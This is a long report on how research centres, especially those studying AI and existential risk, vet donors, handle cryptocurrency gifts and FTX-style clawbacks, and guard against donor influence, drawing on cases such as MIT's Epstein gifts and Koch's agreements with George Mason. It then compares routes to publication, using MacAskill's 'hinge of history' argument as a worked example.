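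All three universities want to know where the money came from. SFOU, a Swiss association that raises money for Oxford, warns donors that it may ask about the source of the funds and their "beneficial owner", the person who really controls them. The founder of a cryptocurrency exchange might have to show how the exchange earned its profits and which company or person is making the gift.

### Grounds for refusal

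Under Cambridge's ethical guidelines, which date from 2001, officials consider whether there is "published evidence" that the money came from activity that evaded tax, violated human-rights conventions, restricted free inquiry or falsified research. They should ignore "mere rumour" about unproven crimes, but take care if a gift could seriously damage the university's reputation.

Oxford's guidelines, reprinted in the *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020) of Christ Church, one of its colleges, require the university to reject the proceeds of crime. Oxford also considers whether a gift would "create a link, or a perceived link" with someone who has had serious bad publicity. But it will consider a donor with a "tarnished" reputation if the behavior that caused it "has clearly ceased". Once the university has approved a donor, it assumes that later gifts are acceptable unless something has changed.

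MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* let it refuse money that came from unlawful activities or "would injure the reputation or standing of the Institute". MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021) list "red lights" for staff to look for in individual donors, including a felony conviction.

### Anonymity, names and second thoughts

A donor can be anonymous to the public but known to the university. Cambridge refuses gifts from people it can't identify, although its fundraising office may hide a donor's name from the department that gets the money. At Oxford, the chief fundraiser must know who the donor is. If the money comes through an intermediary, the University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009) regulations require the chair of the reviewing committee to know too.

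If MIT can't identify a donor within a year, it puts the gift in an unrestricted fund, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A center there could therefore lose a gift that a supporter sent from an unidentified cryptocurrency account.

Oxford has accepted more than £106 million in anonymous donations, according to Cherwell's *Oxford accepted more than £106 million in anonymous donations* (2023). When journalists tried to find out who had given £10 million for a center on Azerbaijan and its region, a tribunal let Oxford keep the name secret. The tribunal praised the university's "detailed and careful scrutiny", according to the Mirror-Spectator's *Judge Rules Oxford University’s Mysterious £10m Donor Will Remain Secret*. John Heathershaw, a professor at Exeter who studies how corrupt elites improve their reputations, told Cherwell that secrecy is a poor safeguard. He said businesspeople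 in a country like Azerbaijan often act for the ruling elite.

Donors may ask to have a post or program named after them. At Cambridge they generally have to pay its full cost, and the benefactions committee must approve the name. MIT can remove a donor's name if keeping it would seriously harm the institute's reputation.

A university can remove a donor's name more easily than it can return the money. Oxford reconsiders a gift if it learns something that might have led it to refuse, provided it couldn't reasonably have known at the time. Cambridge's committee can return or repurpose a gift only "where there are legal grounds for doing so", according to the university's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs* page. Embarrassment alone may not justify returning a gift, because a charity must use its money for its charitable purposes.

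### Why new fortunes are hard to check

Officials can examine decades of accounts and previous grants from an old family foundation, but hardly any from the founder of a four-year-old company. A clean record is weaker evidence of good conduct for a young company than for an old one, because regulators and journalists may not have investigated the young company yet.

It is also hard to tell how rich these donors are. A private company's valuation is usually based on the price investors paid for a small stake, perhaps a year ago, and the founder might be unable to sell any shares until the company goes public. A cryptocurrency's creator may own so many of its tokens that selling them all would make the price collapse. Either donor could be a billionaire on paper and still struggle to raise £2 million in cash.

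The price of a donated asset can also collapse between the pledge and the payment. If a founder pledges 1,000 tokens worth £2,000 each and the price falls by 60%, the center gets £800,000 instead of £2 million. Cambridge prefers to receive the whole gift at once. If a donor pays in installments, the department can wait for all the money before hiring, offer one-year contracts, or agree to cover any missing payments. A small center could also ask the founder to pledge a sum in pounds, so that the founder would bear any fall in the price.

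Some donors also have a stake in what a center studies. A person whose wealth is in an AI company's shares may want research on AI risk for good reasons, but could gain or lose from the findings. Checking the source of the money won't remove that conflict.

### Taking cryptocurrency and selling it

A university can accept a gift of cryptocurrency without holding it by using a specialist payment company, which gives the donor an address to send the tokens to. Most cryptocurrencies have a public record of every transfer, so the company can check whether the tokens have passed through accounts linked to thefts or sanctions. It then sells them and sends the university ordinary money.

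The public record shows which accounts held the tokens, but not who owns those accounts or how the owners earned the money. A founder could buy tokens with money taken from customers' deposits and donate them to the center, and the tokens' history would show nothing wrong. The university therefore has to investigate the donor as well as the tokens.

Cambridge generally sells shares and "other specific financial instruments" as soon as it receives them. If it treated cryptocurrency the same way, the center would miss any later rise in price but would know how many researchers it could afford. Donors sometimes ask the university to keep an asset instead. A center with salaries to pay should resist this, because a fall in price could force it to lay someone off. The university may be unable to sell immediately if the tokens trade so rarely that a large sale would push the price down, or if the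 founder has agreed not to sell them for several years.

### What MIT knew about Epstein

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to sex offenses, one of them involving a minor. MIT had accepted one gift from him before then, $100,000 in 2002 for the research of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and it accepted nine more after the conviction. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* summarizes an investigation by the law firm Goodwin Procter, which found that the ten gifts totaled $850,000. Of this, $525,000 went to the Media Lab, a center for research on technology and design, and $225,000 to Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering.

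Epstein gave Lloyd two gifts of $50,000 in 2012, apparently to test whether MIT would still take his money. The investigators concluded that Lloyd deliberately said nothing about Epstein's record and let mid-level staff process the gifts without checks. MIT's president signed a standard letter of thanks, though there was no evidence that he knew who Epstein was.

MIT's fundraising office discovered Epstein's criminal record in late 2012, according to MIT (2020). In 2013 three vice presidents learned of the record and of a new gift to the Media Lab. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they devised a compromise that let the lab keep taking Epstein's money if the gifts stayed small and he did not publicize them. They hoped this would prevent him from using MIT to repair his reputation.

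Epstein talked about his gifts anyway, and claimed credit for two that he hadn't made. Secrecy made it harder for other people at MIT to object. New England Public Media (2020) found some evidence in leaked emails that senior Media Lab staff tried to limit how many colleagues knew about the gifts. Several employees still warned their superiors, without success. The lab turned down a $25,000 gift in February 2019, after widespread press coverage of Epstein. Its director, Joi Ito, resigned that September.

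MIT then set up an interim gift committee, as well as two groups to review its principles and procedures. Fisher and Suri (2020), in *The Ad Hoc Committees on Principles and Processes*, explain that the groups worked together because principles and procedures are hard to separate. The interim committee later became permanent, with two professors as members.

### Harvard's gifts and its open door

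Epstein's gifts to Harvard came earlier. Leonard (2026), in *Epstein and the Ivy Leagues*, reports that Epstein gave $200,000 in 2002 to support the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who later recommended him for a visiting fellowship. In 2003 he gave $6.5 million to a program in evolutionary biology under Martin Nowak. He had promised $30 million, but he never gave the rest.

Epstein made these gifts at least five years before his conviction, and Harvard refused further money from him afterward. But the gifts had gained him access to the university, and he kept an office on campus until 2018.

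Harvard adopted a new gift policy in 2020. Its provost, Alan Garber, chaired the committee that judged specific donations, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). The policy also stopped fundraisers from asking applicants' relatives for gifts, which addressed a different problem from the one Epstein posed.

More recent documents have drawn attention to Epstein's friendships with academics. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, withdrew from several roles in November 2025 after his emails with Epstein became public. 1430 KASI's *Larry Summers Steps Back From Another Major Role Amid Epstein Backlash* (2025) covered one of these departures. PBS News' *A list of powerful men named in the Epstein files* (2026) describes a much larger set of files that the Justice Department released early in 2026. A gift committee can't do much about private emails and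 dinners. A center that refuses a donor's money should also decide whether that person may still visit, attend its events or keep a title.

### FTX and the law on returning gifts

FTX raised a different problem, because Bankman-Fried had a good reputation when he gave the money. In February 2022, FTX's foundation launched its Future Fund, which supported work on existential risk. The company filed for bankruptcy that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

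Stanford and Effective Ventures, the charity that handled some of GPI's funding, both took FTX money. Both returned money to the bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's assets for its creditors. Other recipients of FTX money included two American nonprofits that work on AI risk, the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety.

A clawback is a demand that a recipient return a gift. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt donor's estate can reclaim gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the donor intended to cheat creditors. It can also reclaim them if the donor was insolvent, meaning its debts exceeded its assets, and got less than fair value in return. A donor normally gets nothing of financial value for a gift, so the estate mainly has to prove insolvency. A charity can't keep the money just because it acted honestly.

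Section 544 also lets the estate use state laws, which typically reach back four years. The Future Fund was nine months old when FTX collapsed, so all its grants fell within even the shorter lookback period. The estate usually has about two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue.

If an individual donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate generally can't reclaim charitable gifts of up to 15% of the donor's income for the year of the gift, unless the donor intended to cheat creditors. Gifts from companies don't have this protection, so a center should ask whether a founder's donation will come from a personal account or the company's.

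British universities can be required to return gifts from a company that becomes insolvent. English law has its own rules for recovering gifts the company made in the previous two years, and a US bankruptcy estate can ask an English court for help.

### When half the money has gone

Suppose a company gives an American university center $1.2 million to employ three researchers for three years. The company then goes bankrupt, and its estate demands all the money back 18 months after the gift. By then the center has spent $600,000.

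The demand goes to the university because the center isn't a legal entity. The university returns the unspent $600,000 and, unless it can negotiate a discount, has to find another $600,000 to replace what the center spent. If it has promised the researchers three years of work, it needs a further $600,000 to pay them for the other 18 months, which brings the total to $1.2 million on top of the unspent money. A large university can afford this, but its officials may ask the center to contribute. The center can't use other donors' restricted gifts, so it may have little to offer except unfilled posts.

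Now suppose an independent nonprofit with annual spending of $1 million receives the same gift. It has $500,000 from other sources, but donors have restricted $300,000 of that to other projects. After returning the unspent part of the gift, it still owes $600,000 but has only $200,000 it can freely use, or about ten weeks of its normal spending.

The estate may accept less than it is owed, since forcing the nonprofit to close could cost more in legal fees than the estate would recover. The two sides might agree on $150,000 immediately and another $150,000 over three years. The estate would then get $900,000 in total, or 75% of the original gift. But the nonprofit would have only $50,000 of free cash left, which is less than three weeks' spending and could easily be used up by a lawyer's bill. It would probably have to lay off the three researchers.

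For a center that accepts these gifts, the main benefit of being part of a university is that one bad gift won't make it insolvent, although the university may still end the research.

### Would vetting have stopped them?

A basic check in 2012 would have found Epstein's conviction, and MIT's own fundraisers found it within months. But MIT had no rule requiring senior officials to refuse his money, or at least explain to a wider group why they wouldn't. Its current committee must record its decisions and reasons, and it includes professors who don't run the fundraising, so three administrators would find it much harder to agree on a secret compromise.

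The rules at Oxford and Cambridge might not have automatically stopped Epstein from giving. Each of the 2012 gifts was small enough for a Cambridge head of department to approve after a brief check, and Oxford's committee would have seen them only if someone had recognized the risk. Epstein could also have argued that his offenses had "clearly ceased" because he had served his sentence. An official who wanted the money might have accepted that argument, and the assumption in favor of later gifts would then have made it easier for Epstein to give more.

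FTX would probably have passed vetting at all three universities. Officials could identify the donor, he had no convictions, and his company appeared to make plenty of money from trading fees. Professional investors who put their own money into FTX also missed the fraud. A university's fundraising office was unlikely to find it, and rejecting gifts from every young company would have turned away many honest donors.

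Oxford's vetting committee declined 12% of the potential donations it considered in 2021–22, by Cherwell's figures, so it evidently does more than approve whatever fundraisers want. But Oxford doesn't publish its reasons, and outsiders can't tell how many of those gifts would have caused harm. Vetting also lets officials who don't depend on a donor's money refuse a gift that a center's director badly needs.

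Vetting also takes time, and most gifts are harmless. If a committee meets once a month, a question that comes up the day after a meeting can delay a gift by four weeks. Reif's *Future of gift acceptance* describes a six-month trial in 2021 in which MIT's committee reviewed about 150 gifts and staff checked nearly 600 smaller ones. The committee concluded that it could return to its higher thresholds, which would send fewer gifts to senior officials, as long as staff continued their reviews.

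Vetting protects centers from donors with known problems, and the burden is reasonable if staff can approve ordinary gifts quickly. It offers little protection against undiscovered fraud. An independent nonprofit can make many of the same checks by searching court records, asking where the money came from and having a board member who didn't solicit the gift approve it. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Creating a Donations Acceptance and Refusal Policy* lists warning signs for British charities, such as odd conditions or complicated bank transfers.

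A cash reserve would help more against another FTX than a longer questionnaire would. In the example above, the nonprofit could have hired two researchers instead of three and spent $400,000 in the first 18 months instead of $600,000. After returning the unspent money, it would have owed $400,000, and its $200,000 of free cash would have covered half of that instead of a third. A more cautious board could spend even less until two years after the payment, when the federal limit would protect the gift if the company was still in business. State law could leave the gift exposed for another two years, which is a long time to leave money unspent if the center studies fast-moving technology.

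## Keeping donors from steering the research

Vetting might keep out another donor like Epstein, but a donor with a clean record can still influence what a center studies. The gift agreement, the contract that sets the terms of a donation, can limit some of this influence. It works best against donors who want to choose staff or control publications. It works less well against a donor who might stop giving, and hardly at all when researchers avoid a subject because they guess a donor would dislike it.

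### Choosing the staff

In spring 2018, George Mason University released ten old agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation, which the industrialist Charles Koch set up. The agreements paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. CBS News reported that the donors could name two of the five members of the committee that chose the professors. Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money* traces these terms to deals from 2007 and 2009, and adds that the foundation could influence how the university evaluated the professors' work. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, admitted to staff that the terms left the university with less academic independence than he would expect from any gift.

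The foundation denied that donors had a say in hiring or firing, and said the grants had helped the university hire professors who won teaching awards (Hardin, 2018, *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*).

The donors' two members could not impose a candidate by themselves, but they gave the donors a say in hiring. They needed only one of the three university members to form a majority, and a candidate they both opposed needed the votes of all three.

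Hardin compared the terms to those of a 2008 grant to Florida State University that critics had already attacked. According to *Examples of Koch demanding undue influence* (2016), a dossier by the foundation's opponents, that agreement gave a foundation-appointed committee a veto over hiring. Florida State's faculty senate investigated in 2011 and found that the agreement allowed "undue, outside influence".

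George Mason later had a committee review hundreds of its gift agreements. UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against the foundation, complained in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee ignored centers like Mercatus, where the disputed posts were.

A gift agreement can easily prevent direct donor influence by leaving all appointments and evaluations to the university, but a director could still hire someone the donor is likely to admire. This risk is greater when a gift pays for one important post, as the Future of Life Institute's grant did for CSER's director.

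### Setting the topics

In January 2019, Facebook announced a $7.5 million, five-year grant to create an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, called it an "initial" grant to an independent center. According to Research Professional News, the institute's planned subjects included transparency, accountability and human rights, so Facebook had not limited it to subjects comfortable for the company.

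The grant still worried people. Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) described a debate about "ethics washing", or paying for ethics research in order to look responsible. *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new AI ethics institute?* (Williams, 2019), in the New Statesman, warned experts that technology companies' money might silence them. These critics wrote within weeks of the announcement, so they had no research to judge. But a broad list of subjects doesn't oblige an institute to ask awkward questions, and it can study AI ethics for five years without looking closely at Facebook.

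A much larger case began in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic pledged $200 million for outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) lists five priorities: workplaces, retraining, income support, ways for workers to share in the gains from AI, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly seven to 40 projects.

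The fund arrived when social scientists badly needed money. In *Where to even begin?*, Haldane (2026) reports that the social science directorate of the US National Science Foundation spent only $95 million in the 2026 fiscal year and made 91 new grants, compared with about 800 in a normal year. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) asks what these "funding-starved" fields would lose by accepting Anthropic's offer.

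Some of the research Anthropic invites could hurt the company, such as studies of taxes on computing power and on AI companies' profits. But all five of its priorities concern how society should adapt to AI, and none covers whether companies should develop it more slowly. Anthropic accepts proposals on other subjects but says it is more likely to fund those that fit its priorities, which gives economists who need grants a reason to choose topics that fit.

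Donors can influence research without anyone writing something false. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on AI companies' grants to philosophers, points out that an author can give weak objections plenty of space and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences. Readers who check the argument still can't see which questions the author decided not to ask.

A gift agreement can state a broad purpose and let the center choose its own projects within it, but the donor still decides which subject to fund.

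### Reading or stopping publications

Donors seldom need to see a paper before publication, so a center can usually refuse them that right. But a company that has shared private data may reasonably want to check that a paper doesn't reveal it. The agreement can give the company 30 days to ask for private details to be removed, but no right to object to the conclusions.

Researchers who write papers with a company's staff are harder to protect from its influence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult public relations staff about sensitive subjects. A professor who co-writes a paper with such scientists may have to accept changes that the university would never let a donor demand.

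A company can also refuse to share data for the next study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies control much of the data that scientists need to study their products. A center that wants to test an AI company's unreleased models has the same problem.

Some companies now promise outsiders control over their own findings. OpenAI made this promise to its external working groups in October 2026, according to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026). Such promises don't solve a problem that an advisory group on mathematics and AI warned of the same month, that companies could steer a field simply by choosing which researchers interpret their systems' results.

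### Stopping the money

Abdalla and Abdalla describe a donor openly punishing a university. Imperial Tobacco had regularly funded an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but it stopped funding the conference after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

Donors rarely need to be so direct to influence research. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2016 George Mason University Law Agreement* (2021) offered up to $10 million over five years for scholarships, but the university's fundraising arm had to request the money each year and wait about two months for an answer. A center that relied on such an agreement to pay its researchers would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting the donor each year.

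In a newer program, the Laude Institute gives eight research teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for $10 million. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the AI company Perplexity, launched the institute. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the US government is adding $17.25 million to a program whose topics favor industry.

Longer grants reduce the pressure but don't remove it. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to Open Philanthropy, CSET's first head was Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* reports a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder and puts its total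 funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by then. The 2021 grant alone came to about $13 million a year, which Georgetown would have struggled to replace. CSET therefore depended on one donor, but that doesn't show that the donor steered its research. Showing that would require examples of reports CSET changed or dropped to please the foundation. General support also left CSET freer than a grant for a single project would have.

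But a donor can influence policy without interfering in any report. Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, and CSET says it has helped shape policy. By founding a center on a subject it cared about, the foundation brought that subject more attention in Washington. Many people would say philanthropy is meant to have this kind of influence, and no gift agreement could prevent it.

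An agreement can set fixed payment dates and require notice before the money ends. It can't oblige a donor to make another grant.

### Fear without a threat

Researchers sometimes censor themselves even when no donor has threatened them. Outsiders can rarely detect this, because unwritten papers leave no trace. One published paper suggests how it might happen.

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Cremer of FHI and Kemp of CSER, argued that the usual ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They objected mainly to the "techno-utopian approach", as they called it, which they considered the most influential in the field. They thought it mixed moral values into what looked like neutral analysis of risks. For example, someone who hopes for a vast technological future will see a permanent loss of industry as a catastrophe, while someone who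 cares more about virtue, freedom or equality may not.

Cremer and Kemp thought these values also affected policy. Many people in the field want to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why that would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They also wanted more democratic decisions about risk, partly because drastic measures to prevent a catastrophe can be dangerous themselves.

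Cremer wrote in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some people tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders. Senior researchers privately warned Cremer and Kemp that critics of leading figures in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, might lose funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether these fears were justified.

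Several funders denied this. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, said it was interested in paying for critiques. Another funder promised not to hold the paper against the authors or their institutions in his decisions.

Other readers blamed the hostility on the paper itself. One thought it covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing for it. The same reader said funders could reasonably stop supporting people who kept making bad arguments. Others replied that funding should not depend on agreeing with the funder, though most of them would probably have accepted that funders may judge quality. But one person pointed out that a funder who finds a conclusion implausible may also be quicker to find the argument weak.

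The funders' replies are good evidence that they did not intend to punish anyone, but weaker evidence that a junior researcher could safely write a similar paper, because rejected applicants seldom learn whether their opinions counted against them. Cremer's account also has limits, since the people who gave the warnings are anonymous and it doesn't include their side. The paper did still appear, under its authors' own names. The clearest harm was that researchers spent time worrying about funders instead of improving the argument.

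### Counting company money

Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. The share rose to 84% when they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 32 out of 33 had ties by this broader measure.

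These percentages may be too high because they leave out professors whose funding was unknown. Professors without company ties were probably more likely to fall into that group, since ruling out a tie takes a complete CV, while a single line is enough to prove one. The overall share with direct company funding would be 29% if none of the professors in that group had it and 73% if all of them did. The four universities are also unusually prestigious, so they may attract more company money than most.

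Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers and found a much lower figure. About 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding, and 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. They consider these figures a lower bound, since authors don't always name their funders. The two studies are compatible, because a professor who once won a Google award may write dozens of papers without Google's money.

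*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed them to readers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

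None of these counts shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may prefer researchers who already agree with them, or those who are good at their jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that companies intended to influence anyone.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect. They found that company ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would fit companies directing attention toward users' behavior and away from their own products. But companies may also find it easier to collaborate on experiments with users, and the team admits it can't settle the question. A better test would follow grant recipients before and after their first grant and compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed getting one.

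The counts also leave out foundations, which matter more to most existential-risk centers than companies do.

### Who gets protection from a university

A university largely shields tenured professors from donors, because their salaries don't depend on a donor's opinion of their work. Teaching income can also pay for some research that no donor wants. But even professors may want a donor's money for assistants and computers, and Abdalla and Abdalla found that many tenured and tenure-track faculty had company funding.

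Researchers on grant-funded contracts get much less protection. If one donor funds a professor's five researchers and then withdraws, the five may lose their jobs even though the professor stays employed. They would be in about the same position at a nonprofit. CSER and FHI mostly employed researchers on such contracts, which may help explain why people at university centers worried about offending Open Philanthropy.

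A university can also give a donor more people to complain to. Open Philanthropy appealed to Oxford's vice-chancellor on FHI's behalf, but a donor who disliked a center's findings could also appeal to university leaders.

Still, a university has people who can expose a bad agreement. Florida State's faculty senate investigated its Koch grant, and George Mason's president admitted the problem three days after a judge examined the university's refusal to release documents. A small nonprofit has no faculty senate, and its gift agreements are usually private. But this protection came late. Florida State's senate investigated three years after the grant, and George Mason's agreements stayed hidden for about a decade.

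### Terms that would have helped

George Mason and Florida State could have avoided most of their trouble by publishing their agreements when they signed them. Few officials would want to defend a donor's seats on a hiring committee in public. A center can combine publication with terms on staff, topics and payment, for example:

> The university alone will choose and evaluate the center's staff. The center will choose its own projects and publish its findings without the donor's approval. The donor will pay on fixed dates and will not withhold a payment because of a finding. If the donor does not plan to renew the gift, it will give 12 months' notice. The university will publish this agreement.

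The promise of notice helps little if the center has no other money. Suppose a center spends £1 million a year and one donor provides £700,000 of it. A reserve of £350,000 would replace that donor's money for six months beyond the year's notice. The center could build the reserve from general support, but probably not from grants for particular projects.

Centers should also disclose more than the grant that paid for a particular paper. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of an AI policy article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Some ties don't involve research money. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board, less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an adviser on AI, according to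 The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He had helped Harvard staff get access to Anthropic's models. There is no sign that he did anything wrong, but readers of his advice would want to know about the connection. A public list of each researcher's funders, paid roles and board seats over the past five years would cover most such cases.

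An intermediary can put some distance between a company and the researchers it funds. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggested that nonprofits could fill this role while still arranging access to companies' data. This arrangement works only if the nonprofit chooses the projects itself and doesn't depend on the same company for its survival.

Self-censorship needs a different remedy, because a frightened researcher may not trust a contract clause. Funders could set aside money for critics and let a panel from outside the field award it. A researcher who wanted to write a paper like *Democratising Risk* could then apply to people whose work it would not criticize.

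## Journals, reports and forum posts

A philosopher with a new argument about human extinction can post it on an online forum immediately, or submit it to a journal and wait years for publication. The choice affects who checks the argument, who reads it and whether it helps the author get a job.

### How long each route takes

In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013), Björk and Solomon measured how long 2,700 papers took to get from submission to publication. Business and economics papers took 18 months on average, twice as long as chemistry papers. The arts and humanities, which include philosophy, were also slow. These averages exclude any time a paper spent at journals that rejected it first. Machine learning is quicker because its researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines. NeurIPS, one of the largest, usually takes submissions in May and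 announces decisions in September.

Papers on the long-term future can take much longer than average to reach a journal. Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" was available from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2019, but *Synthese* didn't publish it until 2023. When GPI closed in 2025, it still listed two of Andreas Mogensen's 2019 papers as working papers (papers made public without peer review), though he may have stopped trying to publish them in journals.

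The table compares the main routes. The times for reports and books are rough estimates.

| Route | Time to appear | Who checks the work | Main readers | Value for an academic career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Hours | Readers, after it appears | People already interested in the subject | Low |
| Institute report | Weeks | Colleagues | Specialists, officials and donors | Low |
| Working paper | Weeks | Colleagues and seminar audiences | Academics | Moderate in economics, lower in philosophy |
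| Conference paper | About four months to a decision | Several anonymous reviewers | Machine-learning researchers | High in machine learning |
| Journal article | One to four years | An editor and anonymous reviewers | Academics in one discipline | High |
| University press book or chapter | Two to six years | The press's reviewers and, for a chapter, the book's editors | Academics, and the public for a few books | High for a book, lower for a chapter |

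### What FHI published

FHI produced journal papers at a high rate when it had little money. In the 21 months from November 2005 to July 2007, it produced 40 journal papers, five books, and 43 other articles and book chapters, and had 32 more journal papers in preparation. The finished journal papers would average ten each for the director and three salaried researchers, though unpaid associates probably wrote some of them.

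Sandberg acknowledges that FHI may have written many of these papers mainly to satisfy funders. Journal papers also mattered for hiring, since faculty from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and needed to understand what candidates had written.

The Future of Humanity Institute also published technical reports for work that did not suit journals. Its *Archived Papers* page lists 26 numbered reports from 2008 to 2024 and describes some papers as "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. The reports include a plan for copying a human brain into a computer, a model of a race between AI developers and a proposal for a British biosecurity institute.

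Sandberg says FHI gave little weight to "the normal academic game", and its unrestricted grants from 2017 onward made that easier. But the grants probably changed what FHI's staff wrote about more than where they published it. FHI issued 14 reports from 2008 to 2016 and 11 from 2017 to 2022, a slight rise from about 1.6 a year to 1.8, even though it had many more researchers by then. *Superintelligence* came out before the large grants, and FHI's staff kept writing for journals and conferences afterward.

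An institute can also be slow to publish when no journal is involved. In a January 2009 blog post, Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. He mentioned that he and Ord were writing a paper about the idea. FHI's report on it, by Toby Newberry and Ord, appeared in 2021.

### From a forum post to a book chapter

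On 3 September 2019, William MacAskill, a philosopher at GPI, posted *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. He asked whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it for a time when it could do more good.

MacAskill thought the present century was unlikely to be the most influential. If civilization can expect to last a million centuries, the prior chance that any particular one is the most influential is one in a million. Early centuries have more future to affect, so he was willing to raise the figure to one in 100,000. Raising it further to 10% would require evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill did not think that informal arguments about AI or extinction were nearly that strong. His final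 estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

Ord replied in the comments that the result depended mostly on the starting probability, and that this probability was wrong. Extinction can happen only once, so an early century is more likely to be the one that contains it. Ord used the mathematician Laplace's rule that if something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly one in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measuring the periods in lifetimes instead of years raises the chance to about 5%.

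MacAskill replied that, by this rule, the first human should have put the chance of being the strongest person ever at 50%, even if billions of others were sure to follow. Ord said he wouldn't use the rule in that case. It suits events that prevent later ones, such as extinction, but a strong person's birth doesn't prevent a stronger person's birth.

This criticism was better than what many journal authors get, and a leading expert made it under his own name. The post drew more than 100 comments, according to History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* In January 2020 MacAskill discussed it on a podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *#68* (2020). That March he added a correction to the post, admitting that he had misstated his starting probability and confused people.

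In September 2020, GPI published MacAskill's formal version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, as a working paper. In it, MacAskill asked whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live, a change he had first suggested in his reply to Ord. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the starting probability is one in 100 million. He dropped an argument about whether the world is a computer simulation and replaced the word "hingeyness", which he thought sounded "too unserious".

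The formal version was fairer to the other side in one respect. The post had only listed reasons to think that the present is special, while the paper examined two of them in detail: humanity still lives on a single planet, and its economy is growing unusually fast. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum post, expresses disappointment that MacAskill no longer gave his own final estimate. The published chapter mentions Ord's objection only in a footnote, where MacAskill calls it a "red herring" and leaves out Ord's explanation of why strength is different.

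Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2022, in a book honoring the philosopher Derek Parfit. The final proof, dated November 2021, still contains a mistake from the working paper. A footnote defines the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, as the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false. That ratio also depends on how likely the claim was before the evidence. The Bayes factor is actually the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. MacAskill's calculation uses the correct definition, so his conclusion doesn't change.

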